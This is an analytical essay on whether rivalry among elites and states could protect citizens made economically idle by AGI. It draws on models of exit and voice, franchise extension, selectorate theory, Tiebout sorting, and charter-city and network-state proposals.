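# Can competition between states and between elites protect citizens whose work is no longer needed?

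## How citizens gain leverage over rulers, and what is left when their work is not needed

Rulers have treated ordinary people very differently across times and places, and one common explanation is that treatment depends on how much rulers need them. Rulers need people to grow food, run factories, pay taxes and serve in armies. Labor leverage is the influence people have over how they are treated because rulers and employers lose something when people stop doing these things. Political scientists have used this idea to explain why parliaments gained power over kings and why countries that live off oil so often stay authoritarian.

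Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the work people now do for pay. With AGI and capable robots, a government could get most of its revenue and armed force from machines. Many of its people would then be economically idle, meaning that their work would add little or nothing to output or state revenue, whether or not they wanted to work. Some people hope that competition would still protect them. Leaders and states both have rivals, and a rival might gain by treating idle citizens well. Others think competition helps only people who have something to offer or withhold.

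### What rulers get from ordinary people

The clearest source of citizens' leverage is the tax revenue their work brings in. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, puts taxes on employment at just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024, and at 46% in the United Kingdom. A government that relies on these taxes loses money when its people are ill, untrained or out of work, so spending on schools and clinics partly pays for itself.

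Employers are in a similar position, as strikes show. Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won a contract that protects them against some uses of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers did not get the total ban they demanded on automated cranes, gates and lorries, but Dorrell reports that they won protection against fully automated equipment. Both groups used their leverage as workers to protect that leverage, which works only while employers still need them.

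How many soldiers a ruler needs depends on the weapons available. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, retells an ancient example from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Ironworking later made it possible to arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced chariots, power became more widely shared and economic inequality fell. The story is perhaps a little too neat, but it is clear enough that a ruler who needs many soldiers has to keep the support of many people.

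People can also hurt a ruler without withholding work. They can riot, leave, or vote the ruler out if they hold the franchise, which means both the right to vote and the set of people who have it. In *Exit, Voice, and the State* (1978), the economist Albert Hirschman divided responses to bad treatment into exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means staying and trying to change things by complaint, protest or vote. Either can reduce a government's legitimacy, the belief at home or abroad that it has a right to rule.

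The other party to the bargain is an elite, the small group that controls a state's offices, armed force or main sources of wealth. Elites are often divided into factions, which compete with one another for power.

### When a protest works

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's scheme into a game between one government and one citizen. The government has just taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax or removing a right. The citizen can accept the loss and get 0. She can exit and get E, the value of her next best option. Or she can use voice to demand the thing back, which reduces her payoff by c. A citizen who stays loyal is worth L to the government in taxes, investment, political support or legitimacy.

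The solution works backwards from the citizen's response to being ignored. If she would stay (E is zero or less), the government keeps both what it took and the citizen, a total of 1 + L, and has no reason to give way. If she would leave, the government must choose between what it took, worth 1, and the citizen, worth L, so it gives way only when L is greater than 1. Clark and colleagues call a government with L greater than 1 dependent on the citizen, and one with L of 1 or less autonomous. A good exit option therefore lets the citizen leave, but it makes the government give way only if the government values her more than what it took.

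East Germany shows both parts. The government needed its people to keep the economy going, and in 1961 it built the Berlin Wall to stop them leaving. They stayed mostly quiet for decades, and most observers thought the regime was stable and fairly independent of its citizens. Then, in May 1989, Hungary opened its border with Austria. East Germans could get out again, crowds filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the party gave in and opened the Wall. In Clark and colleagues' interpretation, the regime had always depended on its citizens and could ignore them only because they had nowhere to go.

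Automation would affect the other half of the condition by lowering L. A government that can replace a citizen's work and taxes with machines loses less when she leaves. But L also includes political support, so a citizen with a vote may still matter to a government that has to win elections. The model also leaves out the threat of an uprising almost entirely. In the model, protest harms the government equally whether or not it gives way, so protest never changes its decision. A real uprising may stop if the government makes concessions, or bring it down if it refuses. Fear of being overthrown can therefore lead rulers to make concessions even when they don't need the rebels' work.

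### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine think that powerful actors (states, companies and other large organizations) care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they affect who stays in power through votes or credible threats. The intelligence curse removes the first reason, because once these actors can earn from AI instead of from people, they "lose their incentives to invest in people."

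The comparison is with oil states, which live mainly on rent, meaning income from owning a scarce asset that needs little of the population's work. Such governments tend to serve their ordinary citizens worse than governments of more diverse economies do, and on this account a large part of the reason is that better schools do not increase oil production. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to build up other industries and a workforce for them. Oil states also still need people in the ministries and the army, but AI and robots could take over that work too. Parents' preference for human teachers would not help much if nobody with money had a reason to fund the school.

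In this account, competition is mostly part of the danger. In the industrial era, countries with educated, prosperous and fairly free populations have tended to outcompete others, so rivalry between states pushed rulers to treat people well. Drago and Laine attribute this to the technology of the time. After AGI, a government that taxed AI firms to give everyone an income might fall behind one that did not. The same worry appears in the literature on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as institutions stop relying on people.

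Norway is the usual counterexample, an oil state whose citizens have done very well. But it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Clark and colleagues find a general pattern: rents make it harder for democracy to emerge, but they have not undone it in Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom or the United States, where it came first. This offers today's democracies only limited reassurance, because the Norwegian state never stopped needing its taxpayers. Drago and Laine put oil's share of its revenue at only about 30%.

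Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, suggest that this line of thought may be "too fatalistic." Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, including the destitute, the disabled and above all the elderly. They see no law of nature that would stop such transfers from continuing forever. This is the best everyday evidence against the curse. But pensioners vote, most of them worked and paid taxes for decades, and the workers who fund their pensions expect to receive pensions themselves. Nobody has yet seen what happens to these transfers when few workers are left to hold that expectation.

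### Where things stood in late 2026

All of this is conditional, because most people who want a job still have one, even though AI does a good deal of skilled work. In the United States, unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That rate makes the economy look somewhat better than it is, because people who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the labor force had shrunk by a million in a year.

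The clearest signs of AI's effect on employment are among people looking for work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, a commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, especially for young workers. They were taking longer to find new jobs, not losing jobs faster. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, estimates that employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and that their earnings fell by 13%. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in the summer of 2026. Both results can be right, because job losses among graduates in the most exposed subjects may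 barely change the average, and a graduate who settles for a worse-paid job is not unemployed.

Radiology suggests why the effect has been so limited. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* counts more than 500 AI imaging products with US regulatory clearance, yet radiologists are in short supply. Reading scans is only part of the job, which also includes checking the patient's history, judging urgency and signing the report. Whether and how soon AI will take over whole jobs of this kind is a separate dispute, and what follows assumes that it will.

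### Competition as a substitute

Competition might still protect citizens whose work is not needed. Factions within a country might seek popular supporters in order to beat each other, but this works only if idle citizens can still belong to a leader's winning coalition, the people whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. States might also compete for prestige, and treat their people well because foreigners are watching.

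States might also compete for residents. The French statesman Turgot expressed this hope in 1778, when he wrote that the asylum America offered to the oppressed would oblige European governments "to be just and enlightened." Hirschman remarks that Turgot was treating the state like a firm that improves its service when customers leave.

A competitive check is a limit on how badly rulers treat people that comes from a rival who would gain by treating them better. For idle citizens to have one, four things need to be true:

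1. There is a real rival, such as a faction that could take office or a country that could take them in.
2. The rival has a reason to want these people's support or presence.
3. They have a way to choose the rival, for instance by voting or by moving.
4. The rivals do not collude, meaning that they have no agreement, open or tacit, to stop competing for public support.

A rival helps these people only if it needs them more than the present rulers do. Clark and colleagues point out that dependence is specific to a particular government and a particular group. The government in office may be able to do without a group that its likely replacement would need, and then a change of government is worth fighting for. If every government that could plausibly rule can do without the group, the group gains nothing from a change. Drago and Laine note that technology companies in Silicon Valley have competed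 for engineers with stock options, free meals and even laundry, because the engineers had skills that made the companies money. The number of companies mattered, but they would not have competed for people they had no wish to hire.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what citizens could still offer rulers if their work were not needed. The obvious answer is their votes, which they can cast whether or not they have jobs. But votes give them leverage only if elections decide who governs, and people who think democracy arose from workers' leverage doubt that such elections would last.

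Citizens are also less often able to choose a rival than it might seem. Hirschman observed that differences in income and wealth make the ability to leave very unequal, and people without wages would start out among the least able to leave.

Collusion among the powerful need not be hostile to citizens. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who each make a yearly transfer to people who own no robots, because the other owners will keep cooperating with them only if they do. Some shock or renegotiation could end the arrangement, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. The recipients would have no part in the bargaining. The owners could also agree to stop the transfers, and competition would then protect the recipients only if an owner could gain by breaking that agreement.

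### How to read the historical cases

In many historical episodes, rivalry coincided with better treatment of citizens, but rulers usually had other reasons to be generous at the time. We therefore need to ask in each case whether rulers needed the beneficiaries as workers, soldiers or taxpayers, or feared them as rebels. If they did, the case may still show that competition helped, but not that competition alone was enough.

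In the 1950s, emigration from Ireland to Britain reached its highest rate in a century and became an election issue. In 1958 Ireland's politicians accepted, without opposition, a national plan to develop the economy and keep people at home. Hirschman contrasts this with East Germany, which faced a similar outflow and built a wall. Competition over residents seems to have worked in Ireland, but neither case tests whether it protects people whose work is not needed. Ireland needed workers because it was trying to industrialize, and East Germany would have had less reason to lock its people in if it had had no use for them.

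Rulers may also provide for citizens because they fear revolt, as the case of Oman suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s and did not rely on taxing his people. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who attribute welfare spending in most of the Gulf monarchies, and especially in Oman, to credible threats of revolt.

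AI may weaken that source of leverage as well. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AGI could greatly strengthen state surveillance and control, though they also describe the opposite danger, that a state could lose legitimacy to private actors with their own AGI. Drago and Laine add that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless, and that a ruler who buys off a revolt can return to repression later. A case that depends on rulers being afraid is therefore a poor guide to a future in which they have little reason to be.

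This test is hard to meet, and it disadvantages the hopeful view more than its critics. Nearly every population in history has been useful or dangerous to its rulers, so clean cases are bound to be scarce, and their scarcity does not prove that competition would fail. Groups whose work was barely needed while real rivals competed around them provide better evidence. It counts for the hopeful view if such groups gained even though rulers had little need or fear of them, and against it if the rivals passed them over.

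## The view that rival elites will recruit people they do not need

When elites disagree, the losing faction may want more people to take part in the argument. Some economists think many people got the vote because members of the elite widened political rights to get something they wanted from other members. If so, outsiders can gain rights by being useful in a dispute among the powerful, even if they are neither useful as workers nor dangerous as rebels. Citizens whose work is no longer needed might be useful in this way too.

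### Too many voters to buy

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, try to explain why Britain's elite extended the vote several times in the nineteenth century with little open violence. This is puzzling because, in standard models of elections, everyone who already has a vote should oppose a wider franchise, since more people would claim a share of the same money. Their explanation depends on the difference between private favors, such as jobs and contracts, which politicians can direct to chosen voters, and public goods, which they cannot.

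In a hypothetical country of 200 people, only an elite of 100 can vote. The government can spend its budget of 100 on favors or on a public good worth 1.6 to each of the 200. If one party promises the public good, its rival can win by promising slightly more than 1.6 each to 62 elite voters, which is as many as the budget can cover and a majority of the 100. The other 38 elite voters and the 100 people without a vote get nothing. Promising favors would not have helped the first party, because the rival could have offered nothing to a few of the recipients and outbid it for nearly all the rest.

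If all 200 people can vote, the rival can still buy only 62 of them, far short of a majority, so it does better to promise the public good as well. Everyone then gets 1.6. The 38 neglected members of the elite gain, and the 62 who used to receive favors lose almost nothing. If members of the elite do not know in advance which group they will be in, they all prefer the wider franchise. The new voters also gain, although nobody needed their work or feared them.

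This works only if the public good is worth between 1 and 2 to each person. If it were worth less than 1, the elite would do better to divide the money among themselves. If it were worth more than 2, the rival could afford to win over fewer than 50 voters, and the candidate offering the public good would win without any reform.

In Lizzeri and Persico's fuller model, some voters readily switch parties for material benefits and others mostly stick with the party they like. Parties concentrate their favors on the switchers, who may be a minority, say 40 of the 100. The other 60 get no favors and less of the public good than they would like. A party that courted the 60 would gain few votes, because many would stay with their usual party, and it would lose more among the 40. If the public good is valuable enough, the neglected voters are a majority of the elite and favor a wider franchise. Without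 a public good, the whole elite opposes a wider franchise.

Ghosal and Proto (2006), in *Enfranchisement, Intra-Elite Conflict and Bargaining*, object that the losers in Lizzeri and Persico's model accept the outcome too readily. If the 38 who got nothing could renegotiate after the election, the promise to give the whole budget to the other 62 would not be credible, and a promise of the public good might win under the old franchise. Lizzeri and Persico's argument therefore fits a country whose elite already accepts election results.

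For idle citizens, it matters more whether the elite would still want public goods that it cannot buy privately. Elites in British cities wanted drains and clean water because cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones. A future elite would still share the climate and the risk of pandemics with everyone else. But it could buy its own filtered water, clinics and guards, so it would have no reason to favor public spending on those things.

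The result holds if the new voters respond to favors about as readily as the elite does, or less readily. Lizzeri and Persico suspect that richer people are harder to sway with money, so an elite that could choose whom to admit would pick the better-off first. People without wages would probably come last. Britain barred people on public assistance from voting until 1917. Idle citizens in today's democracies already have the vote, and on this account an elite that wants public goods has some reason to let them keep it.

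In a similar model, the elite's motive for admitting new members does depend on the work of those left outside. *Why do elites extend property rights* (Langtry 2024) describes an elite that can either seize what outsiders produce or turn it into a public good. Outsiders who expect seizure will not invest. Admitting more members shrinks each member's share of anything seized, until the elite prefers the public good. The elite therefore expands so that the people who remain outside will put in more effort. This motive weakens when more of the country's wealth exists without anyone's effort, because there is more to seize. An economy run mostly by AI would be an extreme case.

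### Factions that enfranchise their allies

The elite may also split over economic policy. *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise* (Llavador and Oxoby, 2004) models a contest between landowners and capitalists. Capitalists want the government to tax and spend on things that make industry more productive, such as railways and education. Landowners would pay the tax and get nothing back. Industrial workers side with the capitalists because the spending would raise their wages, while farm workers want less of it. The party in office decides how much a worker must earn to vote.

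Suppose there are 30 landowners and 50 capitalists. If only they vote, the tax ends up lower than the typical capitalist would like. A capitalist government can raise it by enfranchising 30 industrial workers, who want even more spending than capitalists do and so cancel out the landowners' votes. It stops there because enfranchising more workers would push the tax higher than capitalists want. For a landowners' government, extending the vote to only some workers is the worst outcome, because the income rule lets in the better-paid industrial workers first. It will either keep all workers out or, if farm workers are numerous and conservative enough, let everyone in.

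Otto von Bismarck, the prime minister of Prussia and later German chancellor, took the second course. He introduced universal male suffrage in the North German Confederation in 1867 and in the German Empire in 1871, expecting loyal rural voters to outvote the liberals. When socialists began to benefit, he turned to anti-socialist laws. Factions have been just as ready to stop or reverse an extension of the vote. Denmark's Liberal prime minister J.C. Christensen froze electoral reform when he suspected it would hurt his party, and French conservatives removed 2.8 million men from the electorate in 1850. In Switzerland, however, Liberals extended the vote to about 31% of the population in 1848, and Llavador and Oxoby see no revolutionary threat behind that extension.

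These cases are good evidence that factions recruit outsiders against each other. They are weaker evidence about people whose work is not needed, because the recruits were mostly peasants and workers. In the model, their jobs also made them allies. A factory worker agreed with a factory owner about railways because both earned more from them. Wages could also qualify people to vote. In Sweden, the share of men in towns who could vote rose from 21% to 45% between 1872 and 1908, without any change in the law, as more of them earned enough.

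Idle citizens would not benefit from rising wages, so their main economic interest would be in larger transfers. A faction of the elite might still find them useful if it could make its rivals pay for those transfers. Landowners, for instance, might back a tax on AI companies in return for votes. But if every faction lived on income from AI, it is hard to see why any of them would want millions of new voters asking for a share of it.

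### The vote as insurance

Ghosal and Proto's own model is closer to the situation of idle citizens, because the wealth in it exists whether or not people outside the elites work. Two elites of equal size must divide a surplus, say 100, and neither knows which will be stronger. If they bargain alone, the stronger might take 99 and leave the weaker 1. Before they find out which is stronger, they can agree to enfranchise a large but weak group of outsiders.

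Once the outsiders have the vote, they can gain a little by joining the weaker elite, and together the two are stronger than the other elite. Suppose this alliance could seize 60 of the 100, so that the stronger elite can count on only 40. The outsiders can then propose 40 for each elite and 20 for themselves, and nobody gains by overturning the deal. Each elite's average share falls from 50 to 40, so an elite that cared only about averages would refuse, but a sufficiently cautious one would prefer a certain 40 to an even chance of 99 or 1.

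The outsiders must not know too much about who is stronger. If they did, they would side with the winner, give the weaker elite 1 and keep 59, and the vote would not insure anyone. They also have to act together. Ghosal and Proto contrast India with Nigeria, where poorer voters divided along ethnic and regional lines after independence instead of uniting to oppose the party that had moved against a rival's regional government.

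India is their main case. Only about a tenth of the population had elected the provincial legislatures that chose India's assembly, but the assembly voted unanimously for universal suffrage. Landowners and industrialists often clashed, and neither group clearly dominated. Pakistan, which had a dominant elite, went through four military coups. After the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi assumed emergency powers, voters removed her at the next election, in 1977.

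The vote seems to have protected India's democracy better than it served India's poor. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Gini index of inequality fell only from 35 in 1951 to 32 in 1991. The share of adults over 25 with no schooling was still 60% in 1990, down from 75% in 1960. Ghosal and Proto take this as support for a model in which weak outsiders settle disputes between the strong and get little in return. Their evidence is descriptive, though, and India's poor were not idle, since many worked the land.

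In this model, the outsiders are useful to an elite because they add strength in a fight. Ghosal and Proto compare a breakdown in bargaining to a civil war, and an alliance with the outsiders is strong because there are so many of them. If drones and robots decided such wars, a million unarmed supporters might add nothing to the weaker side, and neither elite would have a reason to insure itself this way. The outsiders could instead strengthen the weaker side with their votes if both elites obeyed election results. But assuming this would defeat the model's purpose, which is to explain how democracy can begin among elites who have made no such commitment.

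### Why large coalitions get public goods

Selectorate theory is about how leaders who want to stay in office will spend the government's money. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, define the selectorate as everyone who has a chance of joining the winning coalition. A leader with 1 million to spend can give 20,000 each to a winning coalition of 50, but only 20 each to a coalition of 50,000. Suppose the same million would buy clean water worth 100 to every resident. The leader with 50 supporters will still hand out money, but the leader with 50,000 will do better to provide the water, which people outside the coalition can drink too.

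This arithmetic holds whether or not the supporters work. To a leader who needs 50,000 votes, a vote from a pensioner or an unemployed person is worth as much as one from an engineer. This is why the theory is probably the best general argument that elections could protect idle citizens.

The size of the selectorate affects how easily supporters can switch to a rival. If a challenger will pick 50 people from a selectorate of 50,000, a supporter who defects has roughly a one in a thousand chance of a place in the next coalition, so most will stay loyal even to a bad ruler. In a democracy the chance is about one half, so leaders have to work harder to keep their supporters.

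Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues illustrate the theory with Leopold II, who was both king of Belgium and personal ruler of the Congo Free State. In Belgium he depended on an elected government, and he supported public works and laws protecting women and children. In the Congo he depended on a small armed force, and he used slave labor to extract ivory and rubber. As many as 10 million people may have died. Leopold badly needed Congolese workers, but this did not protect them, because they could not safely refuse to work. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler needs. But the Belgians had both political representation and useful work, so the comparison cannot show that votes alone would have protected them.

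Later tests broadly support the link between coalition size and public goods. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods the longer they stay in power, but that coalition size matters more. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith) reports that districts with larger coalitions got better access to health care.

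The theory gives less reason to expect that coalitions will stay large. It holds that leaders prefer a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in rigged elections where everyone may vote. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) shows how revenue affects their chances of getting this arrangement. Public goods bring in revenue for a government that taxes its people's work, but some of them, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, also help opponents organize. A ruler threatened with revolt can either provide more public goods to satisfy people or cut these freedoms to make revolt harder.

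When they faced revolutionary pressure, governments with oil rent or foreign aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while governments without such revenue tended to provide more public goods and democratize. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect the harmful effect only where the winning coalition is small. Members of a large coalition usually lose if it shrinks, and few can be sure of surviving a purge, so they have reason to resist one. A small coalition is easier to purge. In 1979 Saddam Hussein read out the names of 68 supposed plotters at a meeting of Iraq's leading officials, and those he had not named cheered. A democracy that still had a large coalition when AI arrived would therefore be in a much better position than a country where most people's votes already counted for little.

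### Taxing AI that citizens own

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), a defense of markets and democracy as institutions for the far future, Goldstein and Salib apply selectorate theory to an economy run largely by AI. They see no obvious reason for the theory to stop working. Leaders would still want to stay in office and need a majority to do so. If AI displaced workers on a large scale, demands for redistribution would come from much of the electorate instead of a small, poor minority. If people received enough money, they would also remain the main customers, so companies would still produce what people wanted.

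Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. They draw on the economist Hazem Beblawi's account of the rentier state, in which most revenue comes from abroad and only a few people are needed to collect it. A typical Gulf state also owns the oil. A government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike today. And if redistribution gave ordinary people enough money to buy their own AI, the government would depend on a large part of the population.

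This is a good reply to anyone who treats all AI income like oil income. But the leverage it describes belongs to people who own AI. Citizens who own none would have no production to shut down, and widespread ownership would depend on redistribution they had not yet won. The distinction between private and state ownership also matters less in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, where revenue counts as free if it does not depend on citizens' willingness to work. Taxes on AI companies would largely fit that description. The companies would still want reliable courts and secure property, which are public goods, but they would have little need for a healthy workforce or freedom of assembly.

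Goldstein and Salib also consider the case in which one private company owns all AI labor. They think voters could easily have the government expropriate the company or regulate it heavily, though this would reduce growth somewhat. They expect this to be stable as long as a small minority of voters generates most of the output, because the majority would keep voting for it. The argument assumes that officials, police and soldiers would enforce the vote against a company on which the whole economy, and perhaps their own equipment, depended. Goldstein and Salib make this claim about societies that are already liberal, and they accept that democratic politics might be extremely different if the government owned a single dominant AGI. They also cite Norway, whose government still answers to its voters, but that government has never stopped needing its taxpayers.

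Goldstein and Salib are more worried about AI systems that can vote. Human voters are costly to produce, and their parents cannot dictate their politics. AI systems would be cheap to copy and easier to shape, so whoever could buy the most computing power might get the most votes. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AI systems that only follow a particular person's orders, or capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast. Without such a rule, a faction short of allies could make its own voters and would not need to recruit idle citizens.

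## The view that states will compete for residents and for standing

People with no ally among their own elite may still benefit when governments compete for residents or for standing abroad. Economists have developed the theory of competition for residents most fully for towns, where moving between them is fairly cheap and requires no visa.

### Choosing a town by its taxes and services

In the 1950s economists saw no good way for a government to find out how much people wanted public goods. Someone who expects to pay for a park according to how much she values it will understate her interest and hope that others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered that people reveal what they want from local government by choosing where to live, much as shoppers reveal what they want by what they buy, with taxes as the prices. A family with children may pick a suburb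 that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer may pick one with a municipal course.

The model makes seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever suits them best.
2. They know how towns differ in taxes and services.
3. They have many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs do not limit where they live. Tiebout suggests supposing that everyone lives on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm its neighbors.
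6. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land is fixed.
7. Towns below that size try to attract residents, and towns above it try to lose them.

In Tiebout's example, a town has 600 yards of beach and needs 500 for its ideal population of 13,000. It cannot double its population without overcrowding the beach, so once it is full it keeps newcomers out with zoning laws or quiet agreements among realtors. If lifeguards across the country win higher wages, taxes rise in every beach town, and residents who care little about the beach have a reason to leave.

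Each of these towns offers a fixed mix of taxes and services, without adjusting it to please residents, and people who like the mix move in. Tiebout thought officials would still have to keep costs down, because one whose taxes were high compared with those of similar towns would soon be out of a job.

There is good evidence that people compare towns when choosing where to live. In *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, Fischel credits the economist Wallace Oates with making the model widely known. Oates found in 1969 that homes in New Jersey cost more in towns that spent more on schools, and less in towns with high property taxes. But this also means that better towns become more expensive, which shuts out people with little money.

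People who are too poor to move might still benefit if others moved. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can be enough to make towns compete. If a town cleans its streets to attract these movers, everyone who lives there benefits. This is probably the best reason to think that competition for residents could help people who can't move.

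Competition for residents protects everyone else only if the people who move want the same things they do. Fortune (2026) reports that Mauritius has announced a visa for wealthy foreigners who invest at least $1 million there within a year of arriving. Part of the attraction is that Mauritius does not tax inheritances or capital gains. Poor Mauritians don't pay these taxes either, but this does very little for them.

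Tiebout's fourth assumption is that nobody needs to work, which makes his model relevant to citizens whose work is no longer needed. Many towns in the model still want more residents, because newcomers share the fixed costs. If a park costs $1 million a year, each resident's share falls from $1,000 to $500 when the population grows from 1,000 to 2,000. But a newcomer who cannot pay makes the park more crowded without reducing anyone's bill, so the town has a reason to keep her out and can use zoning laws to do it.

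Tiebout treats the distribution of income as a separate problem from the supply of public goods. Idle citizens who have dividends or other income they can take with them therefore have real reason for hope under his model. The model also suggests that towns would avoid people who needed the town to support them.

### When leaving helps the people who stay

Albert Hirschman was much less confident that exit would improve anything. His book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) grew out of the question of why Nigeria's railways served their customers badly even though trucks competed with them for long-distance freight. He argued that the railways could count on public money, so they had little reason to worry about losing customers. The customers who switched to trucks were also the ones who would have complained most, and without trucks, their complaints might have forced the railways to improve.

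He saw the same danger in American public schools. When a school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools. The remaining children lose the parents who would have fought hardest to improve the school.

Exit strengthens voice when people can leave but have not yet done so, because their complaints then carry a threat of departure. Loyalty helps because people attached to a place usually try to improve it before leaving. Exit weakens voice when leaving is so easy that nobody bothers to complain, or when only the most capable people can leave. Some rulers have benefited from this. Hirschman noted that governments in Latin America had long encouraged their political opponents to go into exile.

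Much like the Nigerian railways, a state that lived on AI revenue would lose little income when people left. If it paid idle citizens an allowance, it would even save money each time one of them emigrated. People with wealth or rare skills would probably leave first, and idle citizens would lose them as allies. East Germans combined emigration with protest in 1989, but their government needed its citizens more than a state funded by AI would.

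### Standing abroad

Emigration can also embarrass a government that does not need the emigrants. Governments that claim to have a better system than their rivals want foreigners to believe it, because that can bring allies, trade, influence and perhaps legitimacy at home. Such a government loses some of these benefits if outsiders see its people hungry or homeless, and its rivals have a strong incentive to point them out. The Cold War is the usual example.

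The argument that states compete for standing applies better to citizens without work than the argument that they compete for residents. Hunger among people without jobs embarrasses a government as much as hunger among workers. This protection also doesn't depend on people having the money to emigrate or a country that will admit them.

The argument works only if the government values the opinion of some audience, such as undecided countries or its own voters, and a rival could win that audience over. The audience must also be able to compare how people live in the two countries, which is difficult without foreign reporters, visitors or honest statistics.

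Suppose that supporting idle citizens would cost a government 50, and that it would lose 80 if it became known for neglecting them. If outsiders are sure to notice neglect, the government will support them. If there is only an even chance that outsiders will notice, the expected loss from neglect is 40, which is less than the cost of support. A government that can keep reporters out may therefore have no reason to treat these citizens better.

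The 80 also depends on how the rival behaves, because standing is relative. If both governments neglect their idle citizens, neither looks much worse than the other. They might reach that point without any explicit agreement, each cutting support a little when it saw the other do so. They could also raise support in response to each other, since whichever government first treated its people better would gain in the comparison.

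AI could strengthen this kind of rivalry. If two countries each claimed to know the best way to run an economy without workers, the lives of their citizens without work would be the most obvious evidence. But governments can also compete for admiration with space missions, medical discoveries or the AI systems themselves, none of which requires looking after those citizens. A country that could defend and supply itself with machines might also care less about what possible allies thought of it.

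### Building new places to go

If existing governments do not compete hard enough, people could try to start new ones. The economist Paul Romer proposed charter cities in 2009. He thought that bad rules keep many poor countries poor, and that people who profit from those rules block reform. A government could get around this opposition by setting aside empty land and writing a charter for a new city there, perhaps with a trusted foreign government to help enforce it. People could come and go freely, and the same rules would apply to every resident. Romer's favorite example was Hong Kong, whose success under British rule encouraged China to experiment with markets in nearby Shenzhen.

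Romer wanted these cities to take in millions of poor people, which makes the idea more generous than most of its successors. But those residents would have been useful, because they would have come for jobs and employers would have come to hire them.

Madagascar was the first country to show serious interest in a charter city. The project went no further after the president, Marc Ravalomanana, lost power in 2009 following mass protests and an army mutiny. A plan to lease a huge area of farmland to the South Korean company Daewoo had added to the anger.

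Honduras changed its constitution in 2011 to allow such cities. Romer left the project in 2012, after officials made a deal with a developer without telling the transparency commission he was supposed to lead. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), which is openly hostile to the project, reports that the Supreme Court struck down the law in October 2012, after opponents had filed more than 50 constitutional challenges. In December, it says, Congress removed four of the judges who had opposed the law, and in January it passed a new constitutional amendment. The new zones were called ZEDEs, from the Spanish acronym for zones for employment and economic development. Politicians therefore created this new way out of bad government only after overriding the Supreme Court, an existing check on their power.

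Patri Friedman, a software engineer, wanted to avoid host governments as far as possible. In 2008 he co-founded the Seasteading Institute, which promotes permanent settlements at sea. Friedman sees government as an industry with too few suppliers, because starting a new one usually takes a revolution or a war, and switching to another means leaving your home and friends. On the ocean, he argues, founders could start a government without taking anyone's land, and unhappy residents could detach their floating houses and tow them to another settlement. The aim is to engineer the conditions for Tiebout's first assumption, that residents can move freely between governments.

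Open water proved expensive and rough, so the institute looked for a sheltered lagoon. This meant it needed a host country, whose voters could object. In January 2017 it signed a memorandum with French Polynesia to study a floating settlement there. Many local people disliked the idea of a tax haven for rich foreigners, and in 2018 the government said the agreement had expired.

The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan would instead build new states from online communities. *The Network State* (2022) describes a community with a shared purpose that learns to act together, raises money to buy land in many countries, and eventually persuades existing states to recognize it. People would choose a state much as they now choose an online service, and a state that served them badly would lose members.

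The startup Praxis applies this idea to AI in *Singularity Politics*, which predicts that automation will transfer $100 trillion in annual wages, and the influence that goes with them, to a few AI companies closely tied to the government. It says people could respond by joining the government, organizing to bargain with it, or leaving. Praxis advises workers to organize soon, because it is "better to negotiate now than later, when you matter less to production." It also expects groups to bargain by threatening to leave. For example, the technology industry, whose net worth Praxis puts at $2 trillion, might threaten to emigrate unless a government relaxed its regulations and promised not to seize property.

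Praxis hopes to unite this wealth with 2 billion young voters, who it thinks have few assets and little individual leverage. It is not clear what would keep the two groups united, since young people without work would want governments to tax wealth and share it out, and the wealthy members would be threatening to leave to prevent that. Praxis also has yet to acquire territory.

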